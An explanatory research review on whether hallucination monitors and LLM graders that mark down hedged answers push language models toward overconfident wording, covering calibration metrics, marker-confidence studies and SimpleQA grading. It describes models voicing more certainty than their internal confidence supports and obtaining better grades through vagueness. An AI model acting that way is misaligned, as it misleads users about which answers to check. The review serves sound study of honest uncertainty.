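# Do Hallucination Monitors That Penalize Hedging Discourage Honest Expressions of Uncertainty?

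## What are hedging, calibration and hallucination monitoring?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Much of what it writes is accurate, but some is fluent, plausible and false. These false statements are usually called hallucinations. Developers and researchers look for them with automatic tools called hallucination monitors, which check a model's answer against a reference, a source document or other answers from the same model and return a score or a flag. Hedging means wording a claim with doubt, using phrases such as "I think", "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". If a monitor gives an answer a lower score because it contains a hedge, and developers use that score to train the model, they may be training it to sound more certain than is justified.

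Researchers disagree about whether confidence belongs in the definition of a hallucination. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as plausible content that conflicts with established facts or lacks support in the material the model received, whatever its tone. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a model stating incorrect facts "with high confidence". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues for the narrower sense, on the grounds that a suitably hedged error is a hypothesis and readers can treat it as one. The wider sense is the better default because it lets one check separately whether a statement is false and how firmly the model put it.

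### One answer in four wordings

Suppose a user asks in what year the mathematician Leonhard Euler moved from St Petersburg to Berlin. The correct answer is 1741. A model might reply in any of these ways:

- "He moved in 1741."
- "He definitely moved in 1741."
- "I think he moved in 1741, but I'm not sure."
- "I don't know."

The replies that name a year all make the same claim about Euler, so checking a biography would show that they are all right or all wrong. They differ in how much confidence they express. "Definitely" is a strengthener, and "I think" is a weakener, or hedge. Linguists call both epistemic markers, words that show how sure a speaker is. "He moved in 1741" is a plain statement with no marker. "I don't know" makes no claim about Euler, and researchers call it abstention.

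In *Hedged Assertion*, the philosophers Benton and van Elswyk (2020) compare "Jane left the party" with "Jane left the party, I think". Both sentences present the proposition that Jane left, but the speaker takes less responsibility for it in the second. Some hedges do this by reporting a weak attitude ("I believe", "I suspect"), others by pointing to weak evidence ("reportedly", "perhaps"). A speaker can naturally add "but I don't know that she did" to the hedged sentence, while adding it to the plain sentence sounds like a contradiction.

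"How do you know?" is a natural reply to "The monstera wilted" but an odd one to "The monstera wilted, I think". From evidence like this, van Elswyk concludes in *Hedging in discourse* that a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows, and that a hedge replaces this signal with a weaker one. Some philosophers dispute that the evidence supports so strong a conclusion. But if it is even roughly right, a model that drops "I think" moves to a claim of knowledge without adding a word like "definitely". Anyone who looked for overconfidence by counting such words would miss the change.

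Hedges also have uses that have little to do with doubt. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, brought the term into linguistics while studying vague categories, and defined hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". "A chicken is sort of a bird" is roughly true by his account, while "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, since a robin is clearly a bird. In both sentences, "sort of" describes how well the animal fits the category rather than how sure the speaker is. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, studies academic prose and counts as a hedge anything that shows a lack of commitment to a claim or a wish not to put it categorically. Writers hedge to say exactly how far their evidence reaches, to protect themselves if the claim later proves wrong, and to be polite to readers who may disagree, by presenting a view as one possible position. In 56 research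 articles from eight disciplines, Hyland found 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, with 18.5 in philosophy and 9.6 in physics. Philosophers hedge more because their field has fewer settled grounds for accepting a claim.

Language models learn from human text, so their hedges have the same mixture of uses. A monitor that searched for a fixed list of words would flag many that express no doubt about a fact. It would also misclassify some words because, as van Elswyk shows, the same word can hedge in one exchange and not in another. A speaker who answers "Which plant wilted?" with "The monstera probably wilted" is hedging. The same reply to "Which plant *probably* wilted?" is a direct answer, not a hedge.

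### Intrinsic and verbalized confidence

Researchers usually judge whether a hedge is honest by comparing it with the model's intrinsic confidence, which is how strongly the model favors an answer. They can't measure this directly, so they estimate it by asking the model the same question many times. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, take each sentence of an answer, generate new answers to the same question, and use a second language model (an LLM judge) to identify which of them contradict the sentence. The confidence score is the share that do not. For example, if seven of ten new answers are compatible with 1741 and three give other years, the confidence score for 1741 is 0.7.

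The procedure is simpler for questions with fixed options. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, sample a model ten times and take the share of samples that pick the most frequent option. They also read the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters. Both methods measure how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct, so a model that has firmly learned the wrong date will repeat it in all ten samples and score 1.0.

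Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its output. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) divides it into numeric statements, such as "Confidence: 0.78", and linguistic ones, such as "I am not very sure". Linguistic statements have to be converted to numbers before they can be compared with numeric ones, and the conversion is imprecise because people seem to read a hedge as a range. Terranova and colleagues asked ten English-speaking annotators for the lowest and highest confidence that a given wording might convey, and the intervals averaged about 23 percentage points wide.

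Wang and Zhang warn that the confidence expressed in a model's output may reflect a learned communication style more than the model's actual state. To the extent that it does, training can make the prose more or less confident without changing the model's underlying knowledge.

### Calibration and discrimination, with ten answers

Calibration compares stated confidence with results. A model is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, 60% of those at 60%, and so on for every level. The common summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

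$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf is the average confidence of all answers in the bin.

Take a model that answers ten questions and attaches "90% sure" to five answers and "60% sure" to the other five. Four of the first five turn out correct, and two of the second five. At 90% the gap is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. At 60% it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, all of it overconfidence. (Ten answers are far too few for a real measurement: one more correct answer in the 60% bin would have closed its gap completely.)

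Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers, six correct and four wrong, and attaches "60% sure" to each. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence levels don't help a user decide which answers to look up, because correct and wrong answers have the same confidence level. Yona and colleagues use this case to distinguish calibration from usefulness, and the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists it among the ways to "cheat" calibration.

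The second model's confidence scores lack discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For the first model, the correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. For the second model, all 24 pairs tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

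The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being correct. In the table's third case, the first model keeps its two groups of answers but states 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 60%.

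| Confidence attached to the same ten answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

The overconfident model scores slightly better than the one that attaches "60% sure" to every answer, because its confidence tends to be higher when it is correct. Correcting its confidence levels improves the score further without changing how its answers rank by confidence.

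The same applies to uncertainty expressed in words. A model that puts "I think" before every answer is the verbal equivalent of the middle row. A hedge is useful to a reader only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found that models' AUROC for telling correct answers from errors was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce errors to 5% by abstention alone, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28%. The practical case for hedging is that a model that can't reliably tell its errors from its correct answers can still give doubtful answers and mark them as uncertain.

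### Faithful calibration

Calibration and discrimination both measure confidence against the truth. Honesty depends on whether a speaker's words match the speaker's own state of mind. For models, the closest measurable property is faithful calibration, which is how well the confidence conveyed by the model's words matches its intrinsic confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts faithful calibration with the *factual* calibration that most earlier work studied. One measure of faithful calibration, cMFG, compares how decisive an answer sounds to people with how consistently the model repeats it.

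The example of Euler's move shows that correctness and faithfulness can diverge. A model that produces 1740 in all ten samples and states it without hedging is wrong, but its wording fits its intrinsic confidence, and Yona and colleagues would call the error an "honest mistake". Another model produces 1741 in only four of ten samples, happens to give that answer to the user, and also states it without hedging. Its answer is correct but unfaithful, and a monitor that checks only the date will score it as fully correct. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports finding this divergence in tests of actual models.

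Faithful calibration is the more direct standard for the title question. According to Yona and colleagues, it is also more attainable, because it requires only that the wording match the model's internal state, not that this state be right about the world.

### What developers do with a monitor's score

A monitor can change how a model writes only if someone acts on its results. If a developer runs one on a finished model and publishes the hallucination rate, that model stays the same, and the published rate influences how models write only if people compete to improve it.

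Developers can also use a monitor's scores to filter answers. Wang and Zhang suggest that when an answer scores low, the system can withhold it, check it against an outside source, or send the question to a stronger model or a human expert. Liang and colleagues add revising the answer and asking the user for clarification. These steps change what the user reads but not how the model writes. A filter that withheld hedged answers more often than plain ones would therefore make a product sound more confident without changing the model, unless developers later trained it on the answers that got through.

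Developers can also use scores to choose between models. Given two candidate versions, a team may release the one with the lower hallucination rate. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) proposes its detector for a related task, selecting the most trustworthy answer from several models. Selection doesn't change either candidate, but if the monitor gives better scores to a particular style, several rounds of selection will favor models that write in that style.

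A hallucination monitor can discourage hedging most directly through the training reward, a number that training adjusts the model to raise. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), on the interpretation of satellite and aerial images, bases part of the reward on how a detector's score changes between the model's initial response and its revised one: 1.00 for a gain of 0.4 or more, 0.50 for no change, 0.25 for a loss smaller than 0.2, and zero for a larger loss. If a detector used this way took off 0.1 for the word "possibly", a revision that only added that word would earn 0.25 instead of 0.50. Over thousands of examples, the model would learn to leave the word out, whether or not the doubt was justified.

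### Penalizing, ignoring and crediting a hedge

The effect of training a model on such a reward depends on how the monitor treats hedges. The monitor can *penalize* them, scoring "I think he moved in 1741" below "He moved in 1741". It can *ignore* them, removing "I think" and grading only the date. Or it can give *credit* for them, penalizing the wrong date in "I think he moved in 1740" less than the same error stated without a hedge.

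How a monitor should treat hedges depends on which sense of "hallucination" it uses. If any false statement counts, the hedge makes no difference and the monitor should ignore it. If only confident errors count, as Yona and colleagues propose, the monitor has to give credit for the hedge. Neither definition justifies marking down a hedged answer that is true. If a monitor does this, the reason must lie elsewhere, perhaps in grading instructions that value directness or in biases in the LLM judge. How often this happens has to be measured.

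The Brier score is designed to reward honesty, but it still penalizes doubt about a correct answer. A correct answer gets a penalty of 0.16 at 60% confidence and none at 100%. For a wrong answer, doubt reduces the penalty, from 1.0 at 100% confidence to 0.36 at 60%. A flat penalty for hedging worsens the score in both cases. Because both rules mark down hedged correct answers, only a monitor's scores for hedged errors show which kind of rule it applies. A rule that gave credit for hedged errors without penalizing hedged correct answers would have a different flaw, because a model could collect the credit by hedging everything.

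### The links in the title question

The worry that monitors lead models to express false confidence depends on four linked claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **Hedges carry information.** If a model attaches "I think" to correct and wrong answers alike, training the phrase away costs the reader nothing.
2. **Monitors mark hedges down.** A monitor that grades only the claim underneath exerts no direct pressure on the wording.
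3. **The score reaches training or product choices.** Otherwise a biased monitor produces a misleading report and leaves the model alone.
4. **Models respond by sounding surer.** A model under this pressure could instead abstain more often, make fewer claims or become more accurate.

The worry as stated requires all four links in the chain to hold. If any one fails, the monitors are not to blame, but models may still express uncertainty dishonestly, because other pressures in training and the market also affect how confident they sound.

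## Do hedging words show what a model knows?

Language models hedge more often when they are wrong than when they are right, so a hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong. But most of their wrong answers contain no hedge, and whether a model writes "possibly" or "probably" adds little information beyond the fact that it hedged.

### Early tests

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that spans 57 subjects. With the benchmark's standard prompt, only about 5% of answers contained an epistemic marker. The researchers then tried 48 other prompts, including some that asked the model to reason step by step and some that asked it to state how certain it was. When a prompt asked the model how certain it was, the share of answers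 with a marker rose to about 65%.

Across all these prompts, answers with strengtheners were correct 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Hedged answers were therefore usually wrong, but so were almost half of the answers with strengtheners such as "I'm certain." The models used strengtheners in 20% of answers and weakeners in 14%, a difference that Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to training on human preferences.

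Some of the gap between 53% and 32% may come from pooling the models. Two of the smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, used more weakeners than strengtheners. Smaller models usually make more mistakes, so a weakener was partly a sign of which model was answering, not just of how uncertain that model was about the answer.

None of these figures shows whether the models' words matched their own confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared wording with intrinsic confidence instead. They defined the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would give it judging by the wording alone, and estimated the model's confidence from 20 further samples. For an answer that makes one claim, the score is

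$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

The cMFG measure, used to compare models, averages this score so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that never hedges gets 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its average confidence under this weighting is 0.5.

Five models from the GPT and Gemini families never hedged when simply asked for a short answer, even though their repeated answers to the same question often disagreed. They scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra achieved.

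Even that score is weaker than it looks, because a model that worded every answer as an even bet, whatever its confidence, would get 0.75. The average distance between 0.5 and a confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.25. In Yona and colleagues' plots for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and didn't hedge some that they gave inconsistently.

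### Does each hedge have a stable meaning?

These comparisons interpret hedges roughly as people do. But a model could use them differently, for example by reliably writing "perhaps" when its confidence is high. This would mislead readers unfamiliar with the model, but anyone who learned how it uses the word could still interpret it correctly. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) allows for this by defining a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that are correct. If 80% of a model's answers containing "probably" are correct, then "probably" means 80% for that model.

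Liu and Cohan apply the same idea to intrinsic confidence. Their *marker internal confidence* (MIC) is the average confidence of a model in the sentences where it uses a given marker on a given dataset:

$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{s \in S_E} \text{conf}(s)$$

Here $S_E$ is the set of sentences that contain the marker $E$, and conf(s) is the sampling-based confidence score of sentence s. The score is one minus the fraction of 20 new answers that contradict the sentence, where an answer that neither agrees nor contradicts counts as half a contradiction. If 14 new answers agree, four contradict and two do neither, the confidence is 1 − (4 + 1)/20 = 0.75. The LLM judge that looks for contradictions was right on 98% of 300 examples that two people also labeled.

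Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, from the very small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets of factual recall, science exams, language inference and hallucination detection. They prompted the models to hedge precisely and use at most one marker per sentence. They then used another model to extract the markers, and counted the absence of a marker as its own marker, "no hedge". They kept only markers that a model used at least ten times.

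To test whether a marker keeps its meaning, they computed its MIC on one part of a dataset and then measured how far the model's confidence was from that value in new sentences with the same marker. Within a dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. It rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 when the new sentences came from a different dataset. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

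A model can have a small error even if its markers don't distinguish high confidence from low. If it is about equally confident whichever marker it uses, every marker predicts its confidence well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors of all, 0.08 within datasets and 0.12 across them, but the MICs of its different markers were also nearly the same, with a standard deviation of about 8% of their mean.

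The values for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, show how much the meanings of hedging words shift. PopQA has questions about people and works that are often obscure, and SimpleQA has short factual questions chosen to be hard. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a given response contains a hallucination. SciQ has science exam questions.

| Marker | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
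| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The order within each column is mostly sensible, though "might" ranks above "probably" on SimpleQA. The differences between columns are larger. "Possibly" on a science question goes with more confidence (0.86) than "probably" on a question about an obscure author (0.66). For several models, the MICs correlated with accuracy across datasets at above 0.6. Much of the information in a hedge is therefore about how hard the whole set of questions is for the model, and a user who asks one question has no such set for comparison.

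Individual answers can differ greatly from these averages. GPT-5 answered one question with "It was likely Brent", though none of its 20 further samples disagreed. It also wrote that it was "not completely sure" who wrote the pilot of the TV series *Lost*. Its confidence in that answer was 0.80, while the average for that phrase on the same dataset was 0.26.

Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt that tells the model it has excellent awareness of its own uncertainty, which in earlier work had brought models' hedging closer to what human readers expect. In all four models they tested, the MICs of different markers moved closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. So a prompt can make hedging look more appropriate to readers while making individual hedges harder to tell apart by the confidence behind them.

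### Is the choice of hedge informative, or only its presence?

Even if a marker's value changes between datasets, the order of the markers might hold, so that "probably" always goes with more confidence than "possibly". Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by MIC on every dataset and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same on every dataset, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median over the 13 models was 0.77, so the order looks fairly stable.

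Most of this stability came from the "no hedge" category. Without it, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and the median dropped to 0.39. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. The models fairly reliably kept plain statements for answers in which they were more confident, but were much less reliable in choosing among hedges.

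Average confidence can be higher in hedged sentences than in unhedged ones. On SciQ, GPT-5's average confidence was 0.81 in sentences with "most likely" and 0.74 in sentences with no hedge.

Liu and Cohan instructed their models to hedge, which users rarely do. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) recorded the hedges that five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, produced unprompted. They asked each model 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out what the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters judged whether each answer was correct and how it was worded.

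Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so about three quarters of the wrong answers were not hedged. That share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Wording separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, little better than chance.

The incomplete questions are an especially clean test because a model that answers one has to guess what it is about. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, but they hedged these errors only slightly more often than errors on complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

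Two details of the method probably make hedges look less useful than they are. The prompt asked for concise answers, which left little room to express doubt, and the raters grouped "likely" with plain statements, so some "unhedged" answers did express uncertainty. Even with a written rubric, the two raters agreed only moderately at first on how to classify the wording (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect). They agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again. An automatic monitor with a vaguer instruction will probably also be inconsistent about what counts as a hedge.

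The two studies suggest that penalizing all hedges does more damage than penalizing only some would. Little would be lost if a model were trained to replace "possibly" with "probably", since the difference between the two words was already unreliable. But training it to drop both would remove the distinction between hedged and plain answers, which is the most reliable information hedging gives about what the model knows.

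### How people and models use the same phrase

Readers don't have a table of MICs, so they take "very likely" to mean what it means when a person writes it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested how accurate that reading is for models. They used studies in psychology and decision science to collect the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then prompted models to answer questions using such phrases, recorded which answers were correct, and fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers predicted correctness as well as possible. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on SciQ.

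| Phrase | Probability according to people | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

For GPT-4o, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely". The fitted values are safer to read as a rough ranking than as accuracies, because they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and it is hard to believe that every answer with "likely" was wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

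The confidence values people assign to hedging phrases predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school arithmetic problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that more doubtful-sounding answers were more often right. With values fitted to the model, it rose to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model and applied to another gave AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on SciQ, so different models seem to use hedging phrases in partly similar ways.

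Models are much better at interpreting hedges than at using them. Liu and Cohan had Gemini 2.0 Flash score how decisive sentences sound. Its average scores were 0.93 for sentences with "almost certain" and 0.71 for sentences with "likely", close to the medians of 0.95 and 0.70 that people gave these phrases in a survey. On a more varied set of 800 texts, its scores matched human ratings less closely (a correlation of 0.68). Even so, misunderstanding the phrases probably does not explain the mismatch in the table.

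Differences between languages add another source of error. Terranova and colleagues collected confidence ranges for hedged answers in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, from seven to ten speakers of each language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain expressions than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones. Averaged over all expressions, the range was 0.34 to 0.60 in Japanese and 0.47 to 0.69 in Italian.

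They then tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. Averaged across all confidence measures, calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference was not significant. The gap remained after they controlled for accuracy, so models knowing less in languages such as Hindi does not fully explain it. A language model wrote the hedges, and native speakers did not check all of them before the ratings, so odd phrasing may explain some of the differences between languages. A monitor that applied one English-based scale to every language would still use the wrong starting values for the other languages.

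### Words against numbers

If hedges are this imprecise, a developer might prefer the model to state a percentage. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark of four models on three sets of open-ended questions, percentages did better than hedges. The table gives averages for a single answer, with calibration error as a fraction.

| How the model expresses confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
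| Hedging phrase, converted with a fixed table | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Percentage after step-by-step reasoning | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Percentages for two candidate answers | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Percentages for several candidates that add up to 100% | 0.77 | 0.14 |

The top two rows give the fairest comparison, since the model judges only one answer in both, and there the percentages do only slightly better than the phrases. The larger gains come from making the model weigh alternatives. Wang and Zhang suggest the same explanation for the last method, which also lets the model assign some probability to "none of the above". When they averaged over five samples, the phrases improved to an AUROC of 0.79 and the percentages to between 0.81 and 0.83.

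Terranova and colleagues found the opposite order for calibration. On their multiple-choice questions, the probabilities models assigned to the option letters were best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated samples, hedging words, and finally stated percentages. Models favored multiples of five when stating percentages. Some also expressed less than 25% confidence on questions with four options, even though a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

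The studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. Terranova and colleagues used smaller models and seven languages, and converted words to ranges based on human ratings. Wang and Zhang used English questions, included larger models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, and gave each phrase a single value. Whether words or numbers do better probably depends on the model and on how the words are converted. In both studies, words did well enough that a developer would lose something by discarding them.

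Terranova and colleagues also found that asking a model to express its confidence in words when choosing an option made the probabilities of the option letters worse calibrated, raising the average error from 0.11 to 0.28. In their free-form test, the hedging words were better calibrated than the average probability of the words in the answer, but both were very poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.49 and 0.54 respectively.

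### Doubt words in reasoning traces

Many recent models write out a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The doubt in these traces may be more informative than the doubt in final answers. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count hedges such as "maybe" and "not sure" in a trace, count signs of checking such as "let me check", and compute

$$\text{hedge-to-verify ratio} = \frac{\text{hedges}}{\text{checks} + 1}$$

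A trace with six hedges and two checks gets 6/3 = 2. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model then checked its work. Because models phrase things differently, Pandey and colleagues built a separate word list for each model from 90 of its traces, without using information about which answers were correct.

Seven models answered three sets of multiple-choice reasoning questions. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedge, and 96.1% of the answers that followed them were correct. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies roughly 75% for traces with at least one hedge. The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.75, the same as the models' stated percentages, and adding the two measures together raised the AUROC to 0.79.

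The rule works better for some models than for others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced traces without hedges on 53% of questions and answered 98% of those correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced them on only seven of 775 questions and got three of those wrong. For these two models and Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers had only the reasoning summaries that the companies provide. Trace length may explain part of the effect, since short traces have less room for hedges and easy questions tend to produce short traces. Trace length alone had an AUROC of 0.70.

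*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which examines models' explanations of how they classified classroom talk, also reports that tentative words such as "might" and "could" are more common in explanations of wrong answers. The paper suggests that these words may be filler that a model produces when it has no clear line of argument, or a sign of partly successful calibration. Either way, the words can help predict errors, but if they are filler, they are not honest expressions of doubt.

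Some expressions of doubt do not reflect real uncertainty, since a model can write "wait" long after it has settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a reasoning trace after which the model no longer changes its answer, and compares the sentences on either side. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common opening words both before and after that point, in three models and on three sets of mathematics and science problems. Some traces also contain little doubt at all, and in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models that interpret images overused words of certainty relative to hedges in their reasoning.

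If a monitor penalizes hedges in the reasoning trace as well as the final answer, training against it could erase a signal that, in these tests, predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence percentages. A monitor that scores only the final answer puts no direct pressure on hedges in the trace.

### How much would a penalty destroy?

Sadi and colleagues' percentages allow a rough estimate of how much unprompted hedges in final answers help a user find errors. Their five models gave about 1,170 answers, of which about 520 were wrong and 200 were hedged. A user who looked up only the hedged answers would find 128 errors, compared with about 89 from looking up 200 answers at random. If training removed every hedge, this user would have to choose answers at random and would find about 39 fewer errors, or 7 to 8% of all errors. In information terms, knowing whether an answer is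 hedged removes only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether it is wrong.

The loss is small on average because hedges are rare, but it affects the answers where a warning is most useful. On the complete questions alone, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 64% for hedged answers and 35% for the rest. Users have good reason to look up a hedged answer, but without the hedge they would no longer know that.

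A penalty on hedging could do more harm in a product that asks its model to express uncertainty. The prompted hedges in Wang and Zhang's benchmark had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the unprompted ones. The gap is only suggestive because the questions and models differ, but it fits the early finding that models express little uncertainty unless prompted. A penalty applied in training would work against the product's instruction to express uncertainty.

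Comparing several answers to the same question could recover some of the lost information. Wang and Zhang also tested methods that do this and ignore wording, and these had average AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.78. A company could still use such a method on a model that never hedges, but a user who sees one unhedged answer would have to ask the question several more times to get the same information.

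## Do graders and monitors mark hedged answers down?

Most published grading rules ignore hedges and grade only the underlying claim. But many LLM judges mark hedged answers down even though their instructions don't call for it. In 2024 this bias was large in some widely used judges. Newer judges show little of it when they choose between a right answer and a wrong one, but most hallucination graders don't work by comparing answers.

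### Tools that count hedging words

The simplest monitors search a text for words on a list. They can't check whether a claim is true, so their designer has to decide whether hedges count for or against the text. If the designer treated words like "possibly" as signs of a shaky claim, the monitor would penalize every hedge it found, including the justified ones.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a hedge counter to flag missing hedges rather than to mark hedged answers down. An auditing model looks for topics, such as seed oils or the causes of a historical collapse, on which another model states disputed claims with no hedges. The auditor is not allowed to tell the other model to sound certain. A developer who trained against this monitor would get more hedging.

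### Graders with a reference answer

Many hallucination benchmarks give an LLM judge the correct answer and ask whether the model's answer matches it. The best-known is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) of OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its instructions include sample answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, and several of these answers are hedged.

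*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the benchmark to 1,000 cleaner questions and revises the instructions. The table compares the two versions.

| Answer (correct: Malia and Sasha) | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The right names, "but I'm not sure" | correct | correct |
| "It may be" a wrong name | incorrect | incorrect |
| Several possible pairs, one of them right, with no choice between them | incorrect | not attempted |
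| "Malia" | incorrect | incorrect |
| Malia, "but I'm not sure about the other one" | not attempted | not attempted |
| "I don't know" | not attempted | not attempted |

In both versions, a single complete answer gets the same grade whether or not it is hedged. It earns full credit if it is right and counts as a full error if it is wrong, which is consistent with the wider definition of hallucination.

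Some expressions of doubt do improve the grade, though. "Malia" alone is incorrect because it leaves out Sasha, but if the model adds that it doesn't know the second name, the answer is graded "not attempted". Similarly, if the right answer is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect under the original instructions, while "around 100k" is not attempted. "Possibly 100k" would presumably still be incorrect, since it commits to a wrong number. So a model could get a better grade by being vague, but not by honestly saying "possibly".

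Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the judge on only two. But Haas and colleagues looked for the hard cases by having the judge grade each response ten times and reading the responses whose grades varied most. Recurring patterns in these responses included soft refusals and hedges. The grading rule is clear for a short answer that begins with "I think", but less clear for a paragraph that never states its answer directly.

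Their results table also has a column headed "Hedged", with 64.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The column mostly measures abstention rather than hedging, because it contains every answer graded "not attempted", including a bare "I don't know". A hedged answer such as "I think it was 1741" counts as an attempt.

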